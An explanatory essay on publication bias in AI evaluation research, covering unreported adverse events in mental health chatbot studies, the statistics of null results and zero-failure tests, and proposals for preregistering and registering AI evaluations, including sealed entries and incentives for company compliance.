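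Studies of digital mental health tools often omit information about adverse events, and a reader could easily take the omission to mean that none occurred. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* examined 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people, not all of them using AI, and found that only 12 described how the researchers assessed adverse events. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no study that attributed a serious adverse event directly to a chatbot, but many studies gave no information about adverse events.

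Researchers had some excuse with older chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* points out that these delivered prepared content and could do little that was unexpected. Generative chatbots write their own replies, so the excuse no longer applies. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented harms from companion chatbots, such as dependence, in some groups of users, but have not established how large the effect is across the population.

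### A failure that others could use

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which is not an independent laboratory, published one of the best-known failures in safety research. It reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. The team had tested whether these features helped to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the detector's training data. A much simpler detector, trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

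Other researchers could use this result immediately. A group building a detector for a deployed chatbot could start with the simpler method, and anyone still developing sparse autoencoders knew they had to outperform it. The report did not prove sparse autoencoders useless, since the team had tested only some of their uses, and other groups continued to work on them. Publishing a failure is less risky for an established team than for a student looking for a first job.

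### Should researchers publish every failure?

The usual argument for publishing failures is that it saves others from repeating them. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* adds that an evaluation should show where a claim about an AI system stops being true, which successes alone cannot do. Lee argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished made sense when finding one took longer than running it again. Language models can now search huge numbers of these records, which weakens that justification. Lee accepts that the benefit has been argued for but not yet demonstrated.

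One objection is that weak null results, such as those from the small trials in the loneliness example, would mislead people. Lee agrees and warns that publishing many careless failure reports might be worse than publishing none. He proposes sorting failures into three types. A sound experiment with a negative result is almost always worth publishing, while a botched experiment is worth publishing only if others are likely to make the same mistake. In the third type, nobody can tell whether the experiment was sound or botched. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* recommends publishing these results if the question matters, but labeling them inconclusive.

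Writing also takes time, so *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests short research notes for early or uncertain findings. A note could state the claim, the model version and date, the prompts, the comparison, the number of tests and the uncertainty. It might take a day to write, while a full paper takes weeks. But few people will write one if hiring committees ignore such notes. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalise researchers who never write up their funded work.

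When publicising a failure would help attackers, researchers normally tell the developer first and publish the details after the developer has fixed it. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises a less familiar concern, that descriptions of AI systems misbehaving could enter the training data of later models and encourage the same behaviour. Neither concern applies to a study that finds no link between chatbots and loneliness.

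Researchers can at least disclose whether they have left out studies of their own. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings about AI cut its persuasive effect by about 48%, and states that the analysis includes every study the team had run on how such warnings affect political persuasion. A statement like this takes only one sentence to write, but readers have to trust the team, and it doesn't cover anyone else's studies.

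### When a null result is informative

A null result is most useful when it rules out an effect large enough to matter. Researchers should therefore state the smallest effect they care about, preferably before they see the data, and recruit enough people to detect it. In the loneliness example, if that effect is two points on the questionnaire, a trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

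With 50 people per group, a trial that found no difference would have a confidence interval of about four points either way, so the chatbot could still be making people two points lonelier. With 800 per group, the interval would be about one point either way, and the trial would rule out that harm. People can disagree about the smallest effect worth worrying about. A vendor might set it at five points, while a health official might care about one point if 100 million people use the product.

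*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is a good example of an informative null result. It tested whether eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI could shift people's views on a universal basic income. The estimated effect on the vote on a hypothetical ballot proposal was 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. This makes a large shift unlikely, but the interval includes a shift of two points, which would matter to a campaign in a close race.

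The researchers also tested a single conversation in which the AI's persuasion was overt, and it moved people about ten times as far. This shows that their measure could detect persuasion when it occurred, so a bad questionnaire is an unlikely explanation for the null result.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, warns that even large trials cannot detect differences in uncommon harms between groups. AI safety testers often count failures rather than compare groups, and they may find none. If a chatbot refuses all of 300 different requests for dangerous drug advice, its true failure rate could still be above zero.

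If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, it is approximately −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n. After 300 tests with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 1%. If people made a million such requests, the chatbot might answer 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests with no failures.

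The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Rewording one request 300 times also gives much less evidence than making 300 different requests, because the results are not independent.

Testers also have to count only the cases in which the failure could have occurred. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI, a company that develops such software. Clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which the chatbot had failed to provide crisis resources, although they found three mentions of self-injury that received no intervention. Applied to all 20,000 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% for missed suicide risk. But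 the chatbot could make this mistake only when a user was at risk. If users were at risk in 400 conversations, an invented number, the bound would be 0.75%, or 50 times as high.

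## Proposals to preregister and register AI evaluations

The two upper bounds on missed suicide risk, 0.015% and 0.75%, differ only in which conversations the tester counts. A tester who decides this after seeing the results can pick the lower figure. Several groups have recently proposed filing plans for AI evaluations in advance, which would prevent this.

### Plans, lists of studies and lists of models

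"Registering AI" can mean quite different things. Preregistration covers a single study, and researchers can often keep the plan hidden until they choose to release it. If no paper appears, readers may never learn that the plan existed.

A study registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, lists all studies of a certain kind, including those that never report.

Some governments also keep lists of AI products. China requires companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator, and the EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. A parent could use such a list to find out which company makes a companion chatbot, but not to learn that the company ran three trials on loneliness and published one. Investigators can still use a list to decide which products to ask about, as van Leeuwen and colleagues did with Europe's certified radiology software.

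Only the study registry shows what is missing, yet most of the new proposals for AI are about preregistration.

### What the new proposals ask for

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers experiments that treat language models as participants, for example by giving them moral dilemmas or economic games. To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro tested whether models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull a later estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

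The spread exaggerates the problem a little, because each version used a single question and a careful researcher would average over several. But running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers don't have to report the versions they discard.

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template must state the exact model version, its settings, the full text of every prompt and the rule for handling refusals. They must also say how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. If they plan to test three models, they must report all three.

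*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that compare people with and without access to AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should preregister, name one primary outcome, and set rules in advance for pausing or stopping the trial. They should also state who had authority over publication and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing. Free access to a model counts as support, which settles one of the questions that van Lent and colleagues found troublesome in drug research.

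*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for tests of the AI systems themselves. Evaluators file a plan before collecting data and later add a final report that explains any departures from it. Both documents can be private, so a company could follow the protocol without outsiders knowing that the evaluation took place.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which gives voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for published results in *Evaluation Cards*. Their framework includes preregistration, but they leave it to separate systems because a record built from published documents cannot capture an unpublished commitment.

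In their paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues instead want independent auditors to see a developer's confidential records and choose their own measures, rather than check the ones the company selected. An auditor with that access might well come across an unreported study, but the public would learn of it only if the published version of the audit mentioned it.

The nearest thing to a study registry for AI safety is an idea in Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to a database linked to a journal, which would guarantee publication whatever the result. Scher decided against it because reviewing the entries would take up good researchers' time, some work would stay private anyway, and the scheme would fail unless most of the field joined. He suggested cheaper steps, such as small grants for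 writing up negative results.

### Who has used them

Most of these proposals have seen little practical use. Nobody has yet tested whether the 33 guidelines improve research, as their authors acknowledge. Carro and colleagues applied their protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. This shows that people can fill in the forms, but not that doing so changes what evaluators report. The project's web page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, describes a planned repository of sample evaluations.

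Preregistration has had some use in AI. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute uses it to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality, though the institute has given few details. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference. In 2025, *Reproducibility* noted that AI journals and conferences did not require preregistration.

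Individual researchers have also tried preregistration, with mixed success. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI models generalise, planned to evaluate nothing until all sixty training runs had finished, but its software evaluated each run as it ended. The outcomes were therefore known before the researchers corrected a figure in their files and announced the verdict. The paper discloses this and reports no change to the scientific plan that depended on the results. Without the filed plan, readers would have had no reason to ask about the order of events.

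*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, also had a preregistered plan. The paper states that the plan was timestamped before the paper went online. That is weak assurance, because a plan written after the data were collected could also meet that condition.

### An entry for a loneliness trial

A study registry entry would need to be short enough to fill out and specific enough to check. This invented example covers a trial of a companion chatbot.

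| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does eight weeks of daily use make adults lonelier than no use? |
| Model version | Version 4.2, released on 1 March 2027, with no updates for participants during the trial |
| System settings | Memory on, voice off, crisis filter on; full text of the hidden instructions attached |
| Participants | Adults who have not used a companion chatbot in the past six months, assigned at random |
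| Primary outcome | Difference between the groups' average loneliness scores after eight weeks |
| Other outcomes | Hours of use, time spent with friends, signs of dependence, and emergencies, all to be reported |
| Sample size | 490 per group, to leave about 390 after dropouts, for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference |
| Analysis | Compare people by the group they were assigned to, with a 95% confidence interval and a stated method for missing answers |
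| Stopping rule | An independent panel looks once, halfway through, and stops the trial only if the chatbot group is lonelier with a p-value below 0.001 |
| Who has already seen data | The vendor has seen results from a four-week pilot with 60 users; the university team has not; nobody has data from this trial |
| Changes since the pilot | A different loneliness questionnaire, because users found the first one too long |
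| Sponsor's rights | The vendor pays and supplies accounts; it has 30 days to correct facts and ask for the removal of security details; it cannot stop the trial or veto publication |
| Reporting deadline | Results on the registry within 12 months of the last questionnaire; if the trial stops early, the reason within 30 days |

The rows on earlier data may be the most useful. They show that there was a pilot, which outsiders would not otherwise have known about, and that the questionnaire changed after the vendor had seen the results. The explanation may be true, but a reader can now ask what the first questionnaire found.

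The entry's deadline comes from medicine's registries, and most of its other fields come from Vaccaro's template and the trial guidelines. The entry does not use the guidelines' stricter threshold for new claims about what AI causes, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That threshold protects against false alarms but makes a real harm easier to miss. If the chatbot does make people two points lonelier, a trial with 390 people per group would pass the stricter test only about half the time. Getting back to an 80% chance would take about 670 per group.

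The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the expected effect is unknown. A trial planned for 0.3 under the stricter test needs about 300 people per group and would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the two-point harm. A vendor hoping for a null result could therefore follow this advice exactly and still be likely to get one. A registry should let researchers justify a different threshold, particularly when they are looking for harm.

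### What a list of forty studies would add

Suppose a registry lists 40 studies of companion chatbots. Twelve have reported results, and two of those were unfavourable. Without the registry, a reader would see two unfavourable results out of 12, or 17%, and have no way of knowing about the other 28 studies.

With the list, the reader can work out how wrong that figure could be. If all 28 silent studies were favourable, the true share would be 2 out of 40, or 5%. If all 28 were unfavourable, it would be 30 out of 40, or 75%. In general, with N registered studies, r reports and u unfavourable results among them:

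lowest possible share = u / N

highest possible share = (u + N − r) / N

The registry replaces the 17% figure, which was never as precise as it looked, with a range of 5% to 75%. It also gives readers the names, sponsors and deadlines of the 28 unreported studies. Each recovered result narrows the range by 2.5 percentage points. If 20 more studies report and seven of them are unfavourable, the range shrinks to between 22.5% and 42.5%.

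A regulator could estimate the share of unfavourable results without recovering all 28 unreported studies. Suppose it picks ten of them at random, demands their results and finds four unfavourable. The best estimate is that about 11 of the 28 are unfavourable, which makes 13 of all 40 studies, or 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 53%. The regulator has to pick at random because sponsors who volunteer their results are likely to have more favourable ones.

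The calculation gives a range for the share of studies with unfavourable results, but it doesn't measure how serious the harms are. It also depends on the list being complete. If companies had run ten more studies without registering them, the real range would be 4% to 80%, but readers would still think it was 5% to 75%.

### Looking first and registering later

A company can file its plan after seeing a good result, a practice Carro and colleagues call "post-registration". Registered reports have the same weakness. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company could analyse its data before deciding whether to propose a registered report with academics, and the journal would then guarantee to publish a result the company already knew.

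Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to declare what they have already tried. They can still lie on the form, but a false statement is riskier than silence, especially if former employees' testimony or computer logs could be used to disprove it. In the loneliness entry, a vendor that had run a second pilot would have had to make a false statement to hide it.

Carro and colleagues argue that outside feedback on a study plan makes it harder for a company to cheat by running the study first. If reviewers ask for even a small change, such as a longer questionnaire, a company that has already finished the study must run it again to comply. If the first study missed a real harm by chance, a large enough new trial would probably find it.

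Researchers can also register a test for models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports such an experiment. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they filed their full protocol, including a rule for which future models would count. They then ran it on the six eligible models that came out afterwards, so they could not have seen those results when they filed the plan.

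That works well for outsiders but much less well for developers, who can test their own next model long before its release. For developers, someone else would have to control the data. An independent custodian could assign participants to groups and withhold their answers from both the company and the academics until the plan was registered. The 2020 election project had no such custodian.

Custody is harder to arrange for records a platform collects every day, because the company already has them and needs them to run the service. The custodian could at most log who queried the relevant data and when. To be accurate, the study's registry entry would usually have to state that the company may have seen the results.

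### Models that change during a study

A vendor may replace a chatbot's model halfway through an eight-week trial. The simplest response is to keep the old version running for participants, as the sample entry requires. Vaccaro warns that a model's behaviour can change even when its name does not, and recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, which would let others check whether the answers changed.

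Freezing a model during a trial is sometimes a bad idea. If the vendor discovers that the model gives dangerous advice, participants should get the fix at once. Freezing can also make a trial less realistic, since ordinary users receive every update. Researchers could instead register a trial of the product as sold, including updates. The vendor would have to record the date and nature of each change, and the researchers would state in advance how they would compare results before and after each one. Such a rule would have required Meta to disclose its 63 changes to Facebook's feed during the election experiments.

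The result may still be out of date when it appears. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply, which they think can happen within days or weeks. A registry could do the same by marking the loneliness result as a finding about version 4.2 once the vendor replaces that version. It should keep the result on record because, if version 4.2 made people lonelier, the vendor should have to show that something has changed in version 5.

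### Too many tests to register

Reuel and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models, and developers run many more tests that they never publish. If a registry required an entry for every test, readers would struggle to find the loneliness trial among thousands of spelling tests.

A registry needs a rule for which studies companies must register. One option is to require registration whenever a company measures a harm, such as loneliness, injury or discrimination, in its users or in people it has recruited. This would cover Meta's Project Mercury, whose pilot measured depression, anxiety and loneliness, but not an experiment on the colour of a button. The rule would have to include pilots, because otherwise a company could call every study a pilot until it got a result it liked.

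A company could try to avoid this trigger by labeling a measure of loneliness "satisfaction" or by not measuring loneliness at all. Detecting the first would require inspectors who can read the questionnaires. A registry cannot prevent the second, so regulators would have to require certain studies of widely used products.

A developer could run any automated test it liked in private, but it could cite a score as evidence of safety only if it had registered the test first. Under a workable division suggested by Carro and colleagues, the developer specifies in advance which tests it will use to check progress and which it will use to judge the finished model. Only the second group would need an entry, and a single entry could cover all of them. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a reported error rate of 1.7%, the entry would have listed all four sets of medical questions and the 2% limit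 before anyone knew the results.

Vaccaro cites an argument by the economist Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little point when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, since anyone can repeat it. This is a fair point about short tests of a public model, but it does not apply to a trial with 980 people or to a model that its developer has withdrawn. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments also make it easier to search for a version that works, and that published code lets others repeat only the version the researchers kept. Reviewers rarely have time to try the alternatives.

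### Findings that need to stay secret

A public plan to test a new way around a chatbot's safeguards could tell attackers what to try. Scher worried that even leaving dangerous work out of a database would create visible gaps that a newcomer could fill. He also noted that a plan with no published results might reveal that the method had worked.

Sealed entries would address much of the security risk of registering evaluations. The public would see the sponsor, the general subject, the start date and the date on which the seal expires, and a trusted body would hold the rest. For a security test, the general subject could be as vague as "misuse", which would give an attacker very little information. The sponsor could ask for a longer delay while it fixed the problem, but it would have to give the trusted body a reason each time. Researchers could withhold details of a dangerous method, but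 they would have to publish enough to show that they had finished the study and roughly what they found.

A company can use cryptography to show that a sealed plan has not changed. A program turns the document into a short code called a hash. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. The company publishes the hash with a timestamp from an independent service. When it later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. An open-source tool called PRML does this for the metric, dataset and pass mark of an AI evaluation, though it had no paying customers by late August 2026.

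A timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the company had yet to run the study or that this was its only plan. A vendor could seal ten plans for one trial, each naming a different primary outcome, and later open the one that came out best. If the chatbot has no effect on any of the ten outcomes and they are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant. The registry must therefore show how many sealed entries a company has for each product, and all of them must open when they expire. A private hash on the company's own website would provide neither safeguard.

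Most research on loneliness, medical errors or hiring bias does not need to be sealed. If companies could seal any entry just by mentioning security, they could easily hide the studies that customers most need to see.

### Rules that burden outsiders more than companies

Large companies have staff to fill in forms and can run new experiments on millions of users, while independent researchers often have to work with existing data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that some advocates of preregistration consider it unsuitable for such data and regard studies that aren't preregistered as merely exploratory. Taken literally, that standard would let a company dismiss most independent research on social media while presenting its own as rigorous.

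The same problem affects data sharing. A platform's terms may forbid academics from publishing the posts they analysed, which can make their work look less open than the company's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues ask editors not to penalise researchers for restrictions companies impose on them.

Writing a plan is also difficult. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes a trial of a short, two-part form for researchers who build predictive models. In the first part, participants found it hard to turn a broad goal into exact specifications before they had worked on the problem. The form let them report changes before the final test, which seems a sensible compromise. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistration could add stress and make projects longer, but recommended it overall.

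A fair registry would put the strictest duties on whoever sells the product or controls the data. A vendor would have to register every study that met the trigger for registration and would be penalised for leaving one out. An academic reanalysing old posts could file a short form stating the question, the data and what the researcher had already seen. A doctoral student who found a dangerous failure while using a chatbot could publish it at once, labelled as unplanned. The student's report would be as good as a registered study at showing that the failure can occur, but it would be weaker evidence of how often it does.

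Ethics review favours companies too. Universities require a board to approve experiments on people, but according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, journals routinely waive this requirement for experiments run by companies, including some that aimed to alter users' emotions or voting. They want journals to require everyone to get independent ethical approval, perhaps alongside registration. Boards see proposals before studies begin, so their records would also help show what share of the studies that companies attempt go unpublished.

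### Why would a company comply?

A journal's rule affects only research that someone wants to publish there. It worked fairly well for drug trials because companies wanted papers in leading journals to show to doctors. AI vendors can often do without such papers, as the makers of about 59 radiology products on sale in Europe had done by 2023. Vaccaro recommends that conferences ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why, and that public funders require preregistration. Both measures would improve academic research, but they have the same limit, because a company like Meta can study its own product, Instagram, without a public grant.

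Buyers may have more influence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make independent audits a condition of buying the most capable AI systems, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. A hospital group could apply the same idea to registration by buying an AI scribe only if the vendor had registered its safety studies and had no overdue results. This would cost the hospital little, and losing the sale would hurt a vendor more than a critical article in a medical journal would.

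Unlike the scribes that hospitals buy, however, consumer products such as companion chatbots have no institutional buyer, so the pressure would have to come from the law. Legislators could make registration a condition of offering the most widely used products and fine companies that miss deadlines. The American experience with ClinicalTrials.gov suggests they would also need to enforce those fines.
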